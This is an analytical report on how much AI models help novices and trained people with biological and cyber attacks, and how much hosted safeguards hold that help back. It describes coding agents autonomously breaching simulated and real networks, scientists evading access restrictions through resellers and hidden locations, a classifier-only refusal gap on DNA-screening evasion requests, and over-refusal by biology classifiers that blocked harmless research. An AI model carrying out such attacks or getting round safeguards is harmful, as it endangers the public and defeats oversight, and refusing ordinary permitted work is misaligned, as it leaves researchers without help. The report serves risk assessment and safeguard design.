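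There is some direct evidence that trained people use AI better. Anthropic's science fellows, who helped test Mythos 5.1, found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. Testers found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. Some of those errors were large, including figures that turned out to be guesses. The model readily revised its plans when challenged, so the user's main contribution was often to recognise that something needed challenging.

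The Active Site trial is the best evidence against the view that people with some training gain more, since prior experience did not detectably change the effect of AI. Many participants had studied biology, so a very large difference might have shown up. But they all had little or no practical experience, so the trial compared beginners who knew some biology with beginners who knew less. It also had so few completions that it was unlikely to detect a modest difference between them.

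### Expertise from another field

A person can be an expert in one part of a task and a beginner in the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest that such people may use AI to bridge fields. A small experiment at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, shows how this can work on a computer.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how one of the three, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used a coding agent to produce in a weekend a result similar to one that had taken an expert several weeks. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision. The expert had shown that further training could partly restore the ability that a specialised biological model lacked because its developers had filtered its training data.

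According to the researchers, the agent did all the hard parts, including those that required biology. The engineer could still judge whether the computing was going well and made up for some of the agent's lapses, but missed a data error that came back after the agent had fixed it. Someone with more experience of such data might have caught it.

The time saved is hard to interpret because the study had one participant and no control group, and the engineer could use published code that did not exist when the expert did the work. The model improved clearly on the further-training data, but its improvement on new data was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk low because other public models already perform better. They also acknowledge that, given the engineer's background, the study does not show whether someone with neither biology nor software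 skills could do the same.

Even so, the case is evidence against judging what attackers can do with AI by their training in biology. The engineer would have counted as a beginner in most of the trials described so far. On this task, knowing how to direct software mattered more than knowing biology, and the agent supplied much of the software skill too. The experiment involved no laboratory work, where neither kind of knowledge would have replaced practical experience.

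### Are trained people the greater danger?

Some researchers argue that risk assessments should concentrate on trained people because they are already closer to being dangerous. A small improvement could be enough to make them dangerous, while a beginner would need help with almost everything. On this view, trials on beginners give a late warning, because they could still find little effect after trained people had become dangerous.

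The opposing argument is that there are far more beginners, and people who can already do something dangerous don't need AI to do it. Chan and colleagues expect states and similarly equipped groups to gain relatively little for this reason. But they add that even a modest gain may matter more in absolute terms when a group also has specialists, private data and advanced equipment.

Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many trained people and beginners would attempt a harmful project, and how much AI would raise each group's chance of success. Nobody has these numbers. For example, 10 trained people and 1,000 beginners might each attempt one. If AI raised the chance of success by 5 percentage points for the trained people and 0.01 points for the beginners, it would add an expected 0.5 successes among the trained people and 0.1 among the beginners. If the beginners' gain were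 0.1 points instead, AI would add one expected success among them, making them the greater danger. A trial the size of Active Site's could not distinguish these cases, because there would probably be no extra successes in either.

One practical reason to study trained people first is that their gains, if they exist, are more likely to be large enough to measure. This doesn't mean beginners can be ignored, especially as models take over more of the work.

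Anthropic's policy covers both groups. According to MCNAIR, the company already treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its recent tests therefore focus on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

### Five cases of scientists using Claude

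Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases that show what some trained scientists have tried to do with AI outside research trials. Three cases involved research on viruses, and two involved molecules with both medical and harmful uses. The scientists reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, often through resellers. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

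The amount of help varied. In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute, though Claude later helped edit other documents from the same research. In another, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planning experiments, analysing data and writing up results. The filters limited this scientist to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The two projects on molecules went ahead largely without interruption, because the filters were designed to stop beginners from making known weapons.

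None of this shows what the scientists intended, and Anthropic says, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The same research could help people prepare for an epidemic or develop a medicine. Anthropic also points out that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work, as was true of many in the Soviet weapons programme.

Secrecy is also ambiguous evidence of intent. One scientist asked Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague, and several took steps to hide where they were. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, about the cases, and he said nobody could determine from them whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. The scientists might have evaded the restrictions to keep dangerous work secret, or only because they wanted the best tools for their careers. Military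 funding is not decisive either, since armed forces also study infectious diseases to protect their troops. To judge intent, Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding and independent evidence of a weapons programme.

The cases are also unrepresentative, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it found. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it identified about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld details that outsiders would need to check its judgements.

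The cases show real demand from trained users. Working scientists went to considerable trouble to use these models for research that could be misused, and at least some of them found the help useful enough to come back. But a scientist who asks Claude to draft a grant application may be perfectly able to write one. We can't tell how much Claude added without knowing what these scientists would have done otherwise, and Anthropic itself does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

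### The missing laboratory trial

As of mid-2026, no published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained people in a laboratory. The trials with experts ended with a written plan, and the laboratory trials used beginners. Chan and colleagues mention that junior researchers carried out successful experiments with an AI system for gene editing, but that success alone does not show how much the system helped them.

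A trial to determine whether trained people gain more from AI than beginners would need four groups: trained people and beginners, each with and without AI. Researchers would compare how much AI raised the success rates of trained people and beginners, rather than comparing their final success rates. The tasks would have to be hard enough that trained people often failed without AI, but easy enough that some beginners succeeded with it.

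Such a trial would have to be large. With four equal groups and similar variation in each, detecting a difference between the two gains takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of the same size. The Active Site trial was already costly, and people with laboratory training would be harder to recruit than beginners. A cheaper first step would be to give a modest number of biology graduates the same harmless tasks and let half the graduates use AI. This would be the first direct measurement of how much they gain, though it would not show whether they gain more than beginners.

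## How much skill does an AI-assisted cyberattack still require?

Attacking a weakly defended computer network with AI now takes very little skill, because an AI agent can do nearly all the work. As recently as 2025, people who used chatbots still had to carry out the advice themselves, and most of them failed at anything difficult. It is much less certain how far an unskilled person would get against a network that a security team is watching, because most published tests don't include one.

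### A trial with chatbots

The best controlled evidence from the chatbot period comes from a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three exercises between September 2025 and January 2026, each simulating a complete attack as a chain of steps. Half could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other half had no AI. Some participants in the trial were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, which in some cases included a little computer security.

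Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed the exercises. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, and almost everybody failed the harder exercises with or without AI. On the easiest exercise, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants.

An 18-point gap can easily arise by chance in groups of this size. For example, if 38% of 40 novices finished with AI and 20% of 40 finished without it (invented group sizes and rates), the standard 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 37 points. The difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even more uncertain. The result weakly suggests that novices gained more, and Aguirre and colleagues describe it as limited evidence.

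They found a similar pattern in speed. Novices who completed an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would have raised the AI group's average and hidden part of the benefit.

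### Getting started and carrying on

AI helped the novices most on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help people throughout the exercise.

The two kinds of help have very different effects on a long task. The table uses invented numbers for an exercise with three steps that a person must complete in order.

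| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Finishes the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Help in getting started | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Help in carrying out every step | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |

Help in getting started adds only 7.5 points to the completion rate here. It could still matter outside a trial, because it might draw in people who would otherwise have given up early. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies focus on not creating new attackers. They also want researchers to measure the steps where most people get stuck, since a small improvement there could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

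At the time, this trial gave reason to think that lack of skill still prevented most people from carrying out a serious attack. A chatbot could explain the next step, but the user had to carry it out and, if it failed, understand what had gone wrong and ask a useful question about it. Refusals also slowed some participants.

### The same exercises with an agent

Four weeks after the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two models from early 2026. It solved each exercise in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

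| | The trial | The follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Chatbots with models from 2025 | A coding agent with models from early 2026 |
| Who carried out the attack | The participant | The agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour for each exercise |
| Harder exercises | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them all |

Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. The trial measured whether a 2025 chatbot helped people complete the exercises themselves, and its data on that are no less reliable now. The follow-up measured whether a 2026 agent could complete the exercises with almost no help. It could, so a person's inability to do the work was no longer much of an obstacle, and the trial's practical conclusion was out of date by the time RAND published it.

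The follow-up was not a trial of uplift, however, because no novices took part. The researchers who gave the simple instructions understood the exercises, while a real novice might stop the agent too early or believe a false report of success. But a novice has fewer chances to make such mistakes when the agent does the whole task than when the novice has to extract advice one question at a time, as in the biology trials. The follow-up also changed the models and the software around them at the same time, so its results cannot show which change mattered more. Testing the older models as agents and the newer ones as chatbots would separate the two effects.

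Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. Some of the times may therefore be shorter than an attack on an untouched system would take. The finding also suggests that a company that cleans up only partly after one intrusion may make the next one cheaper.

The user still needed some skill to install the agent. Sperisen and colleagues accept that this could daunt a non-technical person, although a chatbot can help with that too. They think it reasonable to assume that novices can already attack many systems whose owners have not fixed known flaws, or will be able to very soon.

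### How long an agent can work without an expert

An unskilled user cannot fix an agent's technical problems, so what that user can achieve depends largely on how much the agent can do without help. According to the news site TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, because agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Results from later in the year have made that finding out of date.

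AISI measures this endurance by how long the same task would take a human expert. The main figure in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

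Two models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored well above even the faster trend, so high that the test could hardly measure them. The test's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without that limit, the success rates are too high to calculate a task length.

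These estimates are rough because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest, and because some tasks that are quick for people are hard for AI. But Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, got similar results in a separate study. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm tested ten security professionals for comparison and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

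AISI has published no newer task-length figure, but it has built much harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Of the two ranges in the May results, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models, without human help, found a route through a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

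| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but a standard 95% interval allows a true success rate as low as 74%. Even so, the change from one generation of models to the next is far too large to be luck. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the cyber range to remain unsolved for much longer.

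OpenAI's "Critical" danger threshold for cybersecurity describes almost exactly this situation, in which attackers no longer need skill. A model can reach it by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

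Other tests still show limits to what models can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured how well the model finds unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy problems, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any problems at the highest level, above hard. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard problems than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels, which presumably reflect what people find difficult, are only a rough guide to what a model can do.

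### Networks that nobody is watching

Nobody tries to stop the attacker on the simulated networks, which gives it a large advantage. An agent can make obvious mistakes, repeat itself and leave traces everywhere without consequences. On a real network, any of these might alert someone who could disconnect a machine, close an account or call in help.

Even a small chance of being caught at each step can make a long attack much less likely to succeed. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, an agent that made no technical mistakes would reach the end about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance were 1%, it would succeed about 72% of the time. An agent with a perfect score in an exercise without defenders could have either success rate against defenders, or a much lower one.

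Zero Energy shares this weakness, although its security was stronger. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests should include active defenders, even though such tests are expensive and their results depend on the defenders' skill. They add that AI may also help defenders, which can't be measured by testing attacks alone. AISI is working on adding active defences to its ranges.

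A low success rate protects each company more than it protects companies as a group. An attacker with a 19% chance of breaching one company has about an 88% chance of breaching at least one of ten similar companies, provided the attempts are independent and failure has no consequences for the attacker. At $168 per attempt, money hardly limits the number of attempts, though a skilled human attacker's time does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

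Anyone who wants such a model free of its developer's control has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, and that wait has shortened. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's exercises, on short tasks, but got only as far as an older Claude model on long attacks.

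If the gap between open-weight and closed models stayed the same, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps closed models have made since April.

### Do skilled teams gain more?

In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more from AI than technical people did. The results of a large competition, published in March 2026, seemed to point the other way. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes results from Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 security puzzles over three days.

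The best teams with AI worked about four times as fast as the best teams without it. Among the weakest teams, those with AI were 12.5% slower, often because their agents got stuck in loops and nobody redirected them. Hack The Box concluded that AI still needs experienced people to supervise it.

Across all active teams, those with AI had a puzzle solve rate 3.2 times as high as those without. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.7 (27% against 16%). Skilled teams gained more speed from AI than other teams did, but it made less difference to what they could solve, presumably because they could already solve more on their own.

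These figures warrant caution because they come from a competition, not a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the others in ability or enthusiasm. Teams were also grouped by their final position, so a mediocre team that got a lot of help from AI could finish near the top and be counted as elite. The training company that published the figures has a commercial interest in finding that AI works best for trained people, although it also published the results that weaken this conclusion.

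A professional criminal group that works four times as fast can attack more victims, while a novice who becomes able to finish an attack adds to the number of attackers. The competition took place before the largest improvements of 2026. When agents need less human help, a skilled supervisor should add less to routine attacks, though perhaps not to the hardest ones.

### Criminals with little skill

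Investigations of real attacks show that some people with little skill already rely on AI for most of the work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes records of more than 1,000 AI agent sessions, which the security research group OALABS recovered from a server the attacker had used. He broke into 14 companies, often giving the agents only vague instructions and letting them fill in the technical work he had not specified.

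This is close to what RAND's follow-up would lead us to expect, but the targets were real companies. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, points out that the attacker was a beginner and left large gaps in his own work. Investigators could read his sessions at length. An agent that can break into a network doesn't necessarily make its user careful, and a user who doesn't understand what the agent did may not notice what it left behind.

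In the second case, an attacker whom Amazon's security staff considered unsophisticated used commercial AI services to break into about 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network. According to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, the attacker gave up when a network was well defended and moved on to an easier one. Amazon concluded that the attacker's advantage lay in "efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

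The cases suggest that ordinary precautions still worked against this kind of attacker in early to mid-2026, at least for the organisations that took them. They are weaker evidence about attacks now, because neither attacker had a model as capable as the ones that solved Zero Energy.

Two cases cannot show how common this is. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* had collected 289 reported attacks involving AI by November 17, 2026. It classified AI as doing some of the attack work itself, beyond assisting a person, in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). The tracker counts published reports, so part of the increase in cases may come from companies looking harder for AI and journalists covering it more. In about half of the cases, the attacker's use of AI has not been directly confirmed. More attention alone would not obviously change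 the share of cases in which AI did some of the work, but that share could also be inflated because autonomous attacks are more newsworthy.

Governments and companies have drawn strong conclusions from such cases. *AI cybersecurity risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes a similar warning from Google in September. Neither warning measures how much skill an attacker still needs, but both fit the direction of the evidence.

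### Why removing facts helps less here

In biology, much of the concern is about particular facts that a model might contain and a user might lack. Computer attacks depend much less on such facts. Security researchers publish many flaws so that people can fix them, and an agent can look these up. Other necessary facts concern the particular network under attack and aren't in any training text, so the agent has to discover them during the attack.

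An agent is effective because it can read unfamiliar code, guess how a system works, test the guess and learn from the result. Constantin reports that the models in the Zero Energy test did this, and also built and repaired their own tools. Programmers fix ordinary bugs the same way. A general coding agent with no special training in attacks was enough for RAND's follow-up.

The pace of improvement also suggests that software and security tasks draw on a shared ability. METR's results imply that the length of software task AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's 4.7 months for security tasks. Similar rates do not prove a common cause. Models can also score higher on both measures simply by working longer without losing track of the task, but that persistence is itself a general skill that customers want.

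To remove this ability by filtering training data, a developer would have to withhold much of what teaches a model to program, which would make it a poor coding assistant. Removing only the security material would also hurt defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it. AISI notes that defenders have already reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

Unlearning has the same problem. Xiao and colleagues' success with WMDP's computer-security questions is useful evidence about facts, but the questions do not test whether the model could still investigate an unfamiliar system and write a program to attack it. A model could lose the textbook answers but keep the skill needed to work them out.

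Some parts of an attack may still be separable. Avoiding detection, for example, has fewer innocent uses than reading code. Roland and colleagues gave computer security its own removable module, but they did not test what the remaining network could do as an agent. A better test would give a model the same attack exercises and ordinary programming work with and without that module, and with access to a search engine both times. If removing the module made its attacks succeed much less often but left its programming ability intact, the case against filtering would be much weaker.

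Hidden facts could also matter for unusual equipment with little public documentation, where an agent has less to look up and fewer chances to experiment safely. For most networks, however, the dangerous ability is one that a model openly uses whenever it fixes a customer's software. A low score on a test of security knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the model could not help an attacker.

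## How much do safeguards around a model hold back?

In published tests, safeguards on the best-protected services block nearly all openly dangerous biology requests. No one yet knows how much they lower a determined attacker's chance of success, because none of the trials described so far tested people using the same model with and without safeguards. Most safeguards work only while a company runs the model on its own machines.

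### The layers of a hosted service

Refusal training changes the model itself. A company can also run classifiers around the model, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects something dangerous, the service can block the exchange or pass the request to a less capable model. Classifiers don't rely on the main model to detect danger, and the company can update them without retraining that model.

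Account monitoring tracks what a customer does over time, since a series of requests may reveal a purpose that no single request does. OpenAI lists detection after the fact as one layer of its protection against cyberattacks, alongside refusals and classifiers. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

Monitoring can catch misuse late. One of the scientists in Anthropic's misuse report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked the scientists it had identified. The Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic has since added stronger safeguards to its latest models.

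The last layer, verified access, loosens the others for people whose identity and work the company has checked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. The public received Fable 5 with full safeguards, and a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Verification can confirm where people work but not their intentions, and a trained attacker is more likely than a beginner to have convincing credentials.

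| Layer | What it does | What happens if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | Decline dangerous requests | They remain at first, but anyone can retrain the model |
| Classifiers | Check requests and answers | Users can run the model without them |
| Account monitoring | Finds suspicious patterns over time | It disappears, because there is no account |
| Verified access | Gives checked users fewer restrictions | It serves no purpose, because everyone has the whole model |

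A company that hosts an open-weight model can add classifiers and monitoring, but these affect only its own customers. For anyone who downloads the model, the only safeguards are those built into the weights. Further training can undo refusals and much unlearning, but the effects of filtering the training data last longer.

### How often models refuse

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on the BioTIER prompts, which include 398 requests that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 harmless ones. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, and the best open-weight model refused 47.1%.

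The least restrictive model by itself answered 95% of the dangerous prompts. A strict policy at one company therefore gives limited protection if a similarly capable model elsewhere will answer. However, many of the permissive models were old or small, and the graders checked only whether an answer contained what the prompt asked for, not whether it was correct or useful. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability, so any reassurance from the permissive models' age or size may not last.

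Companies also change their safeguards after release, so a refusal rate is reliable only for the date of the test. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% after Google began using safeguards outside the model to block requests, with almost no effect on harmless questions. The refusal rates of two other models had fallen by 12 and 15 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8's had barely changed.

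High refusal rates were still far from universal in November. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam had the second-highest refusal rate of 13 models at 64.6%, though the selection of models was different.

LatchBio, a biology software company, found that nearly all refusals by the chat model Grok 4.6 came from the model itself, while the other models it analysed relied overwhelmingly on moderation outside the model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the models that refuse more than 90% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts combine both kinds of safeguard.

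### A failure that customers would not have seen

An overall refusal rate can hide the failure of one layer of safeguards. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on. One benchmark consisted of requests for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Outer classifiers | Requests refused |
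|---|---|---|
| Early version | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | On | 100% |
| Research version with all safeguards removed | Off | 0% |

Without classifiers, comparable early versions of previous models had refused every request on this benchmark. SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI on October 30, received updated versions on November 6, and found that the model now refused every time. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

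Every version with production safeguards refused every request, so an ordinary customer would have been blocked even before the repair. But at that point the blocking depended almost entirely on the classifiers. If they had missed 1% of the requests (an invented figure), the early model would have helped with nearly all of those, and the updated model with almost none. A test of the complete service would have given both models the same perfect score, so testers need access to each layer separately.

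SecureBio wants the model itself to refuse because an attacker might get past the classifiers, or a company might switch them off for trusted users. But a model that refuses everything near the subject is useless to those users. BioTIER's three sets suggest a compromise in which verified researchers can ask about a broad range of sensitive biology, while the model still refuses to discuss a very narrow set of the most dangerous topics.

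A refusal score can also miss partial help. In some cases, the early version replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then continued to assist. SecureBio considers this less risky than full compliance, but warns that the help could still apply to dangerous material. Evidence for the repair is limited because SecureBio confirmed it on the same benchmark that had revealed the fault, and the updated model might do worse on a different kind of request.

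Two layers of safeguards protect best when they fail on different requests. If each misses 5% of harmful requests and their failures are unrelated, 0.25% get past both (0.05 × 0.05). If they miss the same requests, the second layer adds nothing and 5% still get through.

BioTIER gives some reason to expect a model and its classifier to fail on the same subjects. One of BioTIER's most dangerous themes, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. These were models from different companies, not layers of one service, but a company that overlooks a subject when training its model could easily overlook it again when training a classifier.

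The value of these safeguards also depends on what the model could do without them. With refused questions left out, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the practical virology test from Zhang and colleagues' trial of beginners, roughly three times the specialists' score. It did worse at inventing threats. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards. They gave it brief, open-ended requests, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and concluded that it struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. This was only two people's judgement of one exercise, and it does not cover help with known threats.

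### What happened when people met refusals

In RAND's cyberattack trial, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the refusals made participants less efficient.

Refusals may also have made some participants give up, but the trial could not measure this because nobody used the same models without safeguards. They could be one reason AI made so little difference to completion rates, but not the only one, because half of the AI users never had a request refused and almost everybody failed the harder exercises.

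The result seems bleaker in the trial of beginners on computer-based biology problems. Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting information that has both harmless and harmful uses. They conclude that safeguards hardly hindered such use.

That percentage is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes everyone who did not mention a problem with safeguards. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph about their experience. The suggested topics included moments when they felt stuck and times when the model was unhelpful or frustrating, but not safeguards. An AI model then searched the paragraphs for complaints about safeguards. It found some for 10.4% of participants and counted the other 89.6% as having no difficulty. Some of that 89.6% may have met refusals and written about something else.

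The published percentages for the group with AI all match fractions of 77, but the whole study had only 57 participants, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once. A separate label, "LLM refusal", was applied to 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without it. People without AI had no model to refuse them, so the label must often have been applied for some other reason.

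Even a careful survey would have had trouble measuring protection with these tasks. Many of the questions concerned general laboratory skills, which a well-designed safeguard should let a model discuss. Answering them easily serves honest users and is little evidence of how the same service would treat a request for a weapon. When Zhang and colleagues tested four models on their own on a more sensitive virology problem, two of the models refused most or all of the prompts.

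The study could overestimate or underestimate how much safeguards hold back real attackers. Attackers' requests should trigger safeguards more often than exam questions do, and a company may close their accounts. But attackers may be more persistent than participants paid by the hour, and more careful to hide what they want. The participants also used models from 2025, before several companies tightened their safeguards.

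A better trial would divide people into three groups: one with no AI, one with a protected model and one with the same model unprotected. The share of the model's help that safeguards hold back would then be

(success with the unprotected model − success with the protected model) ÷ (success with the unprotected model − success without AI)

If, hypothetically, 50% of participants succeeded using the model without safeguards, 30% using it with safeguards and 10% without the model, the model would add 40 percentage points without safeguards and 20 with them, so the safeguards would hold back half of its help. Researchers could run this trial on a harmless task by setting the safeguards to treat that task as forbidden. Each published trial supplies only part of the comparison. Active Site's laboratory trial ran without classifiers and RAND's cyberattack trial ran with refusals, and their results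 can't be combined because the tasks were too different.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter an attacker better than a refusal, because a refusal reveals the safeguard while a wrong answer wastes the attacker's time. Their trial did not compare the two. The idea also assumes that a company can tell attackers from other users, which went badly in the early months of Fable 5.

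### The cost to everyone else

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older, less capable model, a switch the company calls a fallback. Safeguards on all subjects together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist met the biology classifier constantly, even if a programmer might never have noticed it.

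Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the company's original decision to accept many false alarms (harmless requests that a classifier blocks) in exchange for an earlier release. The company's tests indicated that the model could give an attacker significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. Developing a precise classifier takes time, and waiting for one would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months.

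*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke among users and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result, discuss symptoms or help them study biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the older model, so Fable 5 can't be used for most professional research and drug development.

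The 85% reduction in blocks measures how much less often the classifier interrupts users, but not how well it catches dangerous requests. Suppose a service receives a million biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and its classifier blocks all ten along with 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A revised classifier that cuts blocks by 85% leaves about 1,500. That percentage would be almost the same whether the revised classifier caught all ten dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic checked that its new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and sensitive research content, but did not publish how often it misses such content.

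Some false alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous and useful biology overlap. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the microbe they want to protect against. But many of the original blocks were on work far from this overlap, which is why the company could remove so many by defining harmless uses more carefully.

BioTIER's results also suggest that cautious models can still answer most harmless prompts. Most models with high refusal rates on dangerous prompts answered more than 85% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of dangerous prompts (96.4%), answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts that the strictest models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, so better definitions could reduce these refusals too.

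Anthropic is relying on verified access for professional biologists. It reported in August that it was setting up a programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Until such programmes grow, much of the burden of safeguards falls on researchers whose work could prevent disease. Large institutions will probably find it easier than small laboratories or scientists in poorer countries to prove who they are.

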